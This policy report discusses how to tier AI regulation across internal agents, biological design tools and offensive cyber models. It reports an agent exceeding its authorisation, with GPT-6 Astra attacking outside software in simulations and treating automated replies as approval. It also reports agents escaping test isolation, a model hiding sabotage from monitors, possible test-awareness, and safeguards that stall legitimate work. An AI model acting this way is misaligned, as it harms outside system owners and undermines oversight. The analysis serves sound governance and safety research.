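The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so a rule triggered by public release would not have covered it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that such rules miss internal use. The 2026 cases support this argument, since the agent in the Medicare case was also internal, as was one of the models in Anthropic's tests. Internal agents can be more dangerous than public ones because companies test them without the usual safeguards and run them close to valuable systems, including their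 own.

Existing rules cover some of this. New York will require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development for a model at its Critical level. But a summary of risks doesn't limit what an agent can access. State deadlines for reporting incidents might not have helped either. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it, but New York's 72-hour deadline would probably not apply to a breach with so little known harm, and the report would go to the state, not the victim.

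A rule could instead apply from the moment a developer gives a sufficiently capable model tools that might affect outside systems. Developers know when they do this, and they do it before release. But they also do it constantly during research, so requiring a regulator to approve each training run or test would greatly slow the work, including the safety tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Standing requirements for isolation, monitoring and prompt notice to victims would be more practical than separate approvals.

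### Would better isolation be enough?

One could argue that the companies need better engineering rather than a new legal tier. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access during a test. All three could make these changes without a legal definition of "agent".

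Isolating agents is a strong answer for tests, because an agent in a test seldom needs to touch real systems. But isolation can fail even in tests. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July to fix the problems it had found, and by 8 July agents were again using it to reach the internet. Outside tests, many agents need access to live systems to be useful, so their operators can't simply disconnect them.

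Isolation is a control, and tiers determine who must use it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A rule that linked access to capability would have forced it to do so. OpenAI has now adopted a similar rule for its own research. It requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement extends to all other tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

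That is a combination rule, which OpenAI wrote after a serious failure. The company can relax the rule at any time, and other developers aren't bound by it. Those are the main reasons for putting such a rule into law, since the engineering would be much the same either way.

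## Biological design tools: which ones belong in the top tier?

Lawmakers wrote the frontier-model laws with large general-purpose models in mind, like those behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Biological design tools can be much smaller and may not produce any English text. A law has to cover these tools before it can place them in tiers, and the EU's AI Act may not cover them at all.

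### A protein model under European law

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so scientists can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and runs only on the company's servers, which filter requests for safety. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters, and researchers can download it for free.

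ESM3-large took about 10²⁴ operations to train (Hopkins, 2025, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*), ten times the 10²³ at which the EU's rules for general-purpose models normally begin to apply. But the European Commission's guidelines also require that a model can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so if "language" means human language, ESM3-large isn't a general-purpose model under the guidelines, and its developer has none of the duties that come with that label.

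The Commission can put models below 10²⁵ operations in the stricter, systemic-risk class, but here too the models must already count as general-purpose. The Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the drafters apparently had biology in mind. But the Commission's power may not cover a model that works only with biology.

Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, suggests two ways the EU's AI Office could close the gap with new guidance. It could declare that "language" includes the languages of proteins and DNA, in which the order of units carries meaning much as word order does. Or it could rely on a clause in the guidelines for models that fail the usual test but "exceptionally" display significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3-large works with the sequence, structure and function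 of proteins, and other biological models can build on its results.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find little support in the guidelines for treating protein sequences as a language. The guidelines single out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they exclude, for example, models of weather or other physical systems. The argument that ESM3 is general-purpose has more support in the Act itself. Under one recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data), should count as significantly general. Another recital weakens the argument, because its examples of flexible models all involve text, audio, images or video.

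The generality clause is the better repair because it depends on what a model can do. Calling proteins a language would cover a model because of the form of its output, whether or not it could do anything dangerous. Neither repair alone would put ESM3-large in the systemic-risk class, because its training compute is a tenth of the amount at which the law presumes systemic risk. Hopkins ranked ESM3 first in training compute among about 360 known biological models in the talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*. The Commission would have to designate such models one at a time.

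Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 and then revise its guidelines, perhaps adding a test for models that perform many tasks within one field. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate any model that met the systemic-risk criteria, general-purpose or not, would be more thorough but take much longer. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls, but this would not address misuse inside the EU.

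The smallest version of ESM3 is harder to cover. Qureshi and colleagues probably made a mistake in putting its training compute at about 10²⁴ operations, the figure Hopkins gives for the largest version. The usual method of estimating compute gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, which is about a fifteenth of the EU's lower threshold. The version that people can copy and run without the company's filters would therefore meet neither the compute test nor the language test, and only the generality clause could cover it.

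It is also uncertain whether ESM3 belongs in the stricter class. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation rather than tests, and they acknowledge that obtaining materials and laboratory space remains a serious obstacle. They also cite researchers who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

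### The American compute threshold

The United States briefly had a lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the state laws passed since then cover only general-purpose models.

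The threshold still selected the wrong models, although setting it a thousand times lower seems reasonable for a field with much smaller ones. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, compares two well-known tools. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations and was just above the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures.

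If the government had lowered the threshold enough to cover RFdiffusion, the threshold would also have applied to a huge number of harmless models in university laboratories and companies. One H100 chip, at the training rate assumed earlier, could perform enough operations to reach it in about six days. Regulators would still have needed another way to find the few models that mattered.

More compute also doesn't reliably make a biological model better. Rivera cites ProteinGym, a public set of tests, including tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. GEMME, a model with only a handful of parameters, ranked tenth of 72 on one group of these tests, ahead of some much larger models.

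Rivera would use capability thresholds instead, with a government body working with scientists to decide which capabilities are worrying. One candidate is the ability to infer from a pathogen's genetic sequence how easily it spreads. But few suitable tests exist. The usual ones measure how closely a tool's predictions match laboratory results, which is weak evidence of how much the tool would help someone cause harm. Rivera suggests measuring what non-experts can do with a tool, as evaluators already do for language models.

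Rivera thinks restricting who can use current design tools would probably hinder legitimate science more than it would improve security, because nobody has yet defined the threats clearly. The white paper therefore doesn't support a strict tier today. But Rivera expects riskier tools soon and wants the government to prepare the tests and secure computing facilities before they appear.

### Ranking tools individually

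Another approach is to have experts assess the tools themselves. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this for 57 of the most advanced biological tools in their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as "Red" (high concern), 15 as "Amber" (needing case-by-case assessment), and 29 as neither.

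A later RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), reports that the index rates tools by what a malicious user could do with them, how mature they are and how easily people can get them. A promising method that rarely works therefore causes less concern than a reliable one with the same purpose. ESM3 is rated high priority in the index, as is EVEscape, an academic tool that predicts which mutations might help a virus escape antibodies. Health researchers can use the same predictions to prepare for new variants.

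Thirteen tools would make a manageable top tier. An expert rating can also cover a small tool that a compute threshold would miss. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, Zakaria (2026) calls for structured monitoring of these tools and says they pose a different kind of threat from language models.

An index goes out of date, however, as the pathogen list in the old American policy on dual-use research did. Developers release many new tools each year, and improving an existing one could change its rating. RAND has followed the index with its Risk Index Observatory. A regulator using the ratings would also need to let developers challenge them, because experts can disagree about a tool's possible misuse.

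It is less clear how a law should treat availability. Public release makes a dangerous tool more worrying, but it leaves the regulator with fewer options because people already have copies. Availability is therefore more useful for choosing a control than for setting a tier. If a dangerous tool is unreleased, its developer can keep it on a server and vet its users, as the NTI framework proposes. If the tool is already public, controls on the agents that operate it or on DNA manufacture are more likely to help.

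Publishing the ratings is also risky, because a list of the most dangerous tools could help someone looking for one. RAND keeps a private version of the index. A regulator could do the same and tell each developer only its own rating, but other scientists would then find it harder to learn what makes a tool risky.

### Controlling the training data

A regulator could also classify the data used to train biological models. One proposal would assign data a Biosecurity Data Level from 0 to 4, with tighter controls at higher levels. The reasoning is that a model usually needs data about dangerous properties to predict them well, so controlling a few sensitive datasets could limit many future models.

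Some developers already leave sensitive data out of training voluntarily. For the open version of ESM3, the developers removed viral sequences and sequences that resembled potentially dangerous proteins. The team behind Evo, a model trained on the genomes of microbes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Rivera reports that neither model's general performance suffered much, but that the open version of ESM3 became much worse at predictions about viruses.

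The effect didn't last for Evo, because soon after its release other researchers trained it further on the kind of viral data its developers had excluded. Filtering therefore offers limited protection when anyone can download a model and the missing data is public. Data levels would work better for new, unpublished results, since a regulator can't recall data that laboratories around the world already hold.

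One precedent is the US National Institutes of Health's All of Us programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories. Some of its data is public, but researchers who want individual records must work at an institution that accepts responsibility for them, complete training and agree to a code of conduct. Once approved, they can start new projects without applying again. Rivera considers this a proportionate model for other sensitive data.

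Pathogen data is hard to restrict without harming research, because the same measurements that can train a model to predict what makes a virus more dangerous can also help researchers develop vaccines against it. Large laboratories could generate their own data if they lost access to a public collection, but smaller ones might have to stop their work. Data controls should therefore cover only a small amount of unusually dangerous data.

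### Can agents choose and operate the tools?

Most biological tools are hard to use, which has limited the danger from those already public. GovAI's 2024 paper *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* described novices as unlikely to use them successfully, because the tools require both scientific knowledge and programming skill. If an agent can run the tools, a tier based on how hard they are for people to use will be too low.

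Lee and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with seven models. Four were closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three were open-weight (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). The agents first had to choose suitable tools for 61 biological tasks, once from a list of 53 options and once without a list. They then had to operate EVEscape and ESM3 in simple exercises, with ten attempts at each version of an exercise.

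| Test | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool by function | Name a tool for a stated function, such as designing a protein (32 questions) | Many models scored about 80% or more |
| Choosing a tool for a scenario | Name a tool for a specific and somewhat risky goal (29 questions) | Many scores between about 30% and 70%, with frequent refusals |
| Operating EVEscape | Reproduce published scores for a viral protein | High success rates for many models that attempted it, but not perfect reliability |
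| Operating ESM3 | Produce a new version of a protein that passed basic checks | Good results from the best models on a harmless fluorescent protein; weaker results on an influenza protein |

The agents usually identified what a tool was for and took a sensible approach. Their failures often came from one small mistake, such as mishandling a data file. Grok sometimes gave up because it wrongly assumed the computer wasn't powerful enough. Lee and colleagues think a person following the work could correct many such errors, even without knowing the tool beforehand. The study's results may therefore underestimate what a person and an agent could do together.

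Agents did better on the fluorescent protein when the instructions included more biological detail, but worse on the influenza protein, so an expert can't assume that adding such detail will make an agent more reliable. The two sets of questions about choosing tools are also difficult to compare, because the scenario questions covered different tasks and may have been harder.

Every request involving a Lassa virus protein was either refused by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 or blocked by their developers' filters, while the open-weight models refused much less often. The open-weight models were competitive with the closed ones on the fluorescent protein, although that exercise was too simple to reveal differences at a higher level. If a rule applied only to closed models, people could still use open-weight agents to operate the same tools.

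The study shows that agents can begin to use these tools, but not that they can design a working pathogen. The researchers had already downloaded the tools and installed most of what the agents needed. They made nothing in a laboratory and didn't check whether the proteins would work. They also had no human comparison group, so the study can't show how much an agent would help a novice or an expert.

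### From a design to physical DNA

An earlier RAND study from February 2026 tested whether agents could design DNA for a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in a user's own laboratory. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simulated controls for the machine. The targets were the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein and a segment of the influenza virus genome.

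The older models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently made an error that would have prevented the DNA from assembling correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it and reliably met all the scoring criteria, which included expert review. The error disappeared within one generation of models, so it was not a lasting safeguard.

The researchers also had one of the fluorescent protein designs made. An agent running on o3, one of the older models, produced the design, and its laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. Bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green under ultraviolet light. This is stronger evidence than a computer score because the physical product worked, but the protein was well known and harmless, and skilled people did the laboratory work.

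Four of the models refused every influenza request. Two of them, o3 and Claude Opus 4, also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. According to the summary, RAND warned against treating the refusals as effective protection, because the researchers had not seriously tried to get around them.

*ABC-Bench*, a set of tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares AI agents with human experts, which RAND's June study did not do. Its tasks include writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments, and every agent tested outperformed the median expert. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes those experts as biologists with doctorates, at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding. The agents were consistently strong on well-documented technical work but had mixed results on tasks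 that required biological creativity. SecureBio concludes that AI makes some technical steps more accessible but can't yet automate the whole process.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work, however, comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

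Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. The reported P value of 0.759 means that a difference at least this large would be likely even if the models had no effect. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish the work, which is a reason not to assume that a high score on a biology test translates into skill at a laboratory bench.

However, so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. If ten people with AI and five without it had finished, the completion rate would have been roughly twice as high with AI, but the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual steps, though that advantage wasn't statistically significant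 either. The same people attempted many of the steps, so the 16 results aren't independent.

The trial also took place between June and August 2025. Its participants asked models for help and then did the work by hand, whereas the agents in RAND's 2026 studies operated software themselves. A newer agent might save a user weeks of computer work but still be little help with a contaminated sample. Because the participants were novices, the trial can't show whether an agent with design tools would help a trained scientist create something more dangerous than the scientist could alone.

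The results are compatible because they measure different parts of the process. Agents are becoming good at the computer work, while the trial suggests that laboratory work remained a serious barrier for novices in 2025. A new trial with current agents would be the best way to find out whether that barrier has weakened. It should include people with some laboratory training, who may gain more from an agent than complete beginners do.

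### Does an agent change a tool's tier?

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that some risks come from combining agents with biological tools. An agent could help less skilled people use existing tools, and it could help experts produce more dangerous designs by coordinating several tools. Testing the agent and the tools separately might miss both effects, so the forum wants developers to test them together.

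The evidence for the first effect is stronger. RAND has shown that agents can operate some tools, but nobody has measured how much this helps a real user. For the second effect, the forum mostly describes what could happen as agents improve. Its brief therefore gives good reason to test combinations, but it doesn't show that every combination belongs in the top tier.

An agent lets more people use a design tool and work faster with it, but doesn't make the tool's predictions more accurate. A regulator should therefore rate a tool on what a competent user can do with it, and shouldn't lower the rating because the software is hard to use. This matters most before release, since a developer can't withdraw a public tool when a better agent arrives a few months later.

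Whoever connects the agent to the tools should bear most of the extra duties for the combination. A company that offers an agent with 20 biological tools can test the whole system, limit the riskiest functions to vetted scientists and record what the agent does. The forum suggests that monitors examine tool calls, code and data as well as the conversation, because the purpose of the work may not be clear from any single message.

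On current evidence, the earlier grid was right to put an agent with powerful design tools and a cloud-laboratory account in the top tier. An agent that has such tools and can order DNA should be there too. Either could take over some of the physical work that most of the novices failed to complete. An agent that runs the same tools but can't order anything could stay one tier lower unless tests showed that it gave serious help with a biological weapon.

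This rule wouldn't prevent someone from running an open-weight agent with downloaded tools on their own computer. The Frontier Model Forum also considers safeguards inside individual tools unlikely to be enough. Both problems make controls outside the software more important, especially where a digital design becomes physical DNA.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers can screen orders and customers without knowing which model produced a design, or whether a model was involved. Screening also leaves scientists free to use design software without registering, since it applies only when they order DNA.

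The US government issued updated guidance for suppliers in 2023 and a broader framework in 2024, which it was revising in September 2025. The UK has published similar guidance, and New Zealand was considering a law. But Rivera found that American screening was voluntary and that no federal body had the authority to audit it. Private tests suggested that some suppliers' checks were inadequate. Suppliers that screen carefully also bear costs that careless competitors avoid, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory.

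AI makes it harder to screen for dangerous sequences. Rivera cites a study in which several widely used screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. The developers then updated the programs. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded programs can detect some of these altered sequences but will need continual improvement. Rivera also wants research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

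Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that benchtop synthesisers may let laboratories avoid commercial suppliers. Regulators could require screening in the machines too, although tamper-proof controls would probably be difficult to maintain, according to the article. They could also require manufacturers to check who buys the machines.

Even strict screening comes late in the process, and Rivera recommends using it alongside earlier controls. Compulsory screening would still be a better first step than an elaborate tier system for every biological model. It would require regular inspections of a limited number of suppliers and manufacturers, whereas a tier system would have to track more than 1,100 tools in dozens of countries. Governments could then reserve tiers for the few tools experts rate most dangerous and for agents that can turn their designs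 into physical experiments.

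## Offensive cyber systems: can a rule separate attack from defence?

A dangerous biological design has to be made into physical DNA before it can hurt anyone, so governments can check it at that step. Attack code has no such step, because it is ready to use as soon as a model has written it. A rule for cyber systems therefore has to distinguish attackers from defenders while they work, even though their work looks much the same.

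Suppose a bank hires a tester to examine its website, and she finds a flaw that would let a stranger log in as any customer. She writes a short program that exploits the flaw to show the bank how serious it is. A thief would take the same steps with the same tools, but would then use the flaw instead of reporting it. An AI model that helped both would receive almost identical requests.

A rule has to rely on some fact other than the skill involved. The main candidates are the target, the owner's permission, the user and the scale of the activity:

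| Fact | Typical defence | Typical attack | Where the distinction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The tester's own or her client's system | Somebody else's system | A flaw in one copy of a program exists in every copy |
| Authorisation | The owner has agreed in writing | The owner knows nothing about it | People can forge a permission, and an agent can exceed a real one |
| User | A known security team | A criminal or an unknown person | A thief can steal an approved account |
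| Scale | One organisation | Thousands of strangers | Some security companies lawfully scan much of the internet |

Requiring the target owner's permission works for a bank's live website, which has one owner, but works badly for software that anyone can install. A researcher studying a popular browser needs nobody's permission because she works on a copy on her own computer, but an attacker could use what she finds against the browser's other users.

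### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

Governments once tried to avoid these questions by defining a dangerous kind of software in purely technical terms. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and related technology, and each applies the shared lists through its own law. In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", hoping to restrain surveillance companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

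The definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either take or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) explains that the members restricted the products people use to create, deliver or control such software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

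Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this design because it covered the systems that run a spyware operation but not the malware that ends up on a victim's device. Many security researchers disagreed. An article in Just Security questioned whether the hidden program a security auditor installs on a machine really differs from the tool she uses to install it. The control on technical knowledge was a bigger problem. A researcher who explained a new attack technique to a foreign software company might need an export licence, even though the company needed the explanation to fix its product.

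Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced the problem to the phrase "standard execution path". A program's code doesn't show which of its possible behaviours are standard. That depends on what its programmers intended, and they may be wrong about what the program does. Rare behaviour can be deliberate, as when developers keep an old feature for compatibility. In effect, the definition covered anything that made a program do something its programmers hadn't intended, which includes debuggers (the tools programmers use to find errors) and many security patches.

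The Wassenaar text exempted some of these tools by name but could not list them all. Its wording on defeating protections didn't narrow the definition much either, because defenders routinely have to defeat ransomware's own protections to recover a machine.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control, under which it would have refused licences by default for products that included or supported exploits for previously unknown flaws. Cybersecurity companies, researchers and universities protested that the limits would hamper their collaboration, as Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016) reported. Joint comments from the digital-rights group EFF (2015) described human rights abuses that spyware exports had made easier, but still warned that the rules would affect important research and testing tools. The department never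 put that version into force.

### The exemptions of 2017 and 2021

The Wassenaar members narrowed the control in December 2017. They exempted technical knowledge shared to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted products that only deliver software updates, if they run with the permission of the system's owner or operator.

The Commerce Department published a rule in October 2021 that took effect the following March. It lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without a licence, but is stricter about government customers in certain countries. The exemption also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

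Each of these changes made the control depend on purpose, users or authorisation, factors the original definition was meant to leave out. The changes made the control much more workable, but the debate continued. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) still found many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

A law that copied the 2013 approach for AI might restrict any model that can write code to exploit a software flaw. It would then apply to many good coding models, including those that companies use to test their own products. If the law also kept the words "specially designed", it might miss the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes ordinary business software, so its developer could argue that it was not specially designed for intrusion. A company that had trained a weaker model for security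 work could not make that argument.

A better rule would define the capability by a result, such as taking over a well-defended network without human help. Nobody would then have to decide what a program's standard behaviour is. The definition would still cover defenders' best tools, so the law shouldn't treat the capability as wrongful in itself. The law could use capability to decide which models need controls, and authorisation to decide what each user may do with those models.

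### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI tests for results of this kind on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model reportedly completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10.

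Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation of it. The website Tech Jack Solutions gives a later figure of 3 of 10, along with the later figure for Mythos, but says it could not confirm either from AISI's own page. Ten attempts are also too few to compare results precisely. Even if Mythos had not improved at all, chance could produce a gap of three or more between its two sets of attempts about a quarter of the time.

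The results from Zero Energy, which AISI published on 1 December, are much clearer. This range has stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

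AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network was small and had no real users, and it had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login credentials. But better supporting software or a skilled human partner might have improved the models' results.

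The missing human defenders may matter most. In separate tests by the security lab Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored almost the same on challenges about evading detection (52% against 51%). Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own testers saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The tests used different targets, and OpenAI let Astra read the source code and run up to 64 helper agents, which may explain the difference.

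Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Zero Energy test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many have weaker security than they should (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

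### Agents that go beyond their authorisation

A legal test based on authorisation has to apply to the agent's actions as well as the user's. If a security team has permission to test one network and its agent attacks another, the team's good intentions don't protect the other network's owner. Agents have already attacked real organisations in this way, and in September AISI reported a simulated test of how often GPT-6 Astra would do so.

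Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity, and that no live system was involved.

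OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its best-aligned model so far. On 9 September it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's result a few weeks later supported that warning.

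Clear instructions can make an agent much less likely to attack outside systems. In an earlier AISI test, Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had told it whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions forbade it. Gooding reports these figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket. Since one sentence of instruction reduced the attack rate 30-fold, a rule could reasonably require every operator of such an agent to state in writing which systems it may access.

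A written scope is not enough. In the September test, Astra still carried out some complete attacks after AISI had limited it to listed local systems. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably hadn't come from a person. As with the "GO" message in the Hugging Face attack, the agent's software needs to check that the approval came from a person with authority over the target.

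AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real outsiders. It is better evidence that a more capable model can be worse at staying within what it is authorised to do, at least in some settings.

### How Astra reached the Critical tier

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* rates a model's cyber capability as High if it can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The difference between the two tiers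 is therefore largely how widely the skill applies and how little human help the model needs.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of new test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

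Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. It might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. Astra again did much better than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In the browser assessment, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some normal protections. It then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

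OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning. The company released the model two days later. Under the designation, OpenAI could release the model publicly only after judging its safeguards sufficient.

### The public and restricted versions

At launch, the public version of Astra reviewed code for security problems and fixed them, but it refused more advanced requests, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw could be exploited. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced work. OpenAI planned to relax some restrictions for vetted defenders through Daybreak. Daybreak's guide says that only approved organisations can use Astra with reduced safeguards.

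The public safeguards have several layers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check for those it fails to refuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a model that refuses more requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The other layers would have had to stop the remaining 8.5%.

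OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes hide sabotage from the company's monitors when testers told it to. Gooding adds that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes.

### Which trigger mattered?

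OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier because of its capability. It made that decision before the public could connect the model to anything, and would have made the same decision whoever the customers were. The definition only assumed access, since OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI then restricted access as one of its controls, and which of the model's skills were available depended on the user.

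A trigger based on permissions would have missed a customer who asked Astra for attack code in an ordinary chat window and ran it elsewhere. Vetting users regardless of model capability would have put the same burden on people using much weaker coding models.

Access could still matter a great deal for models in the top tier. We can't tell how much from the Zero Energy runs, because AISI didn't compare different levels of access. AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network. If Astra does equally well from both positions, limiting its initial access would offer little protection. If it usually fails from outside, even the most capable models would be much safer without a foothold inside the network, and there would be better evidence for a rule that combines capability and access.

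Recent attacks suggest that OpenAI's definition should put more weight on scale. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which took services down. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that they exploited familiar weaknesses and that the AI tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks were just faster, cheaper and more persistent. A tier limited to models that can develop new exploits for hardened systems would miss models that can only try old exploits on thousands of neglected systems.

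A provider could limit how many separate organisations an account may test in a day, and ask for proof of authorisation above that number. The Foundation for American Innovation has suggested a similar limit for agents, a "risk budget" that caps their total exposure over a long task. Attackers could divide the work among many accounts, so the provider would also have to look for connected accounts. These limits would not constrain attackers who ran an open-weight model themselves.

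### Defensive work that the safeguards block

Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. In the programming interface that businesses use, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A long repair that a company left its agent to do overnight could therefore be unfinished in the morning.

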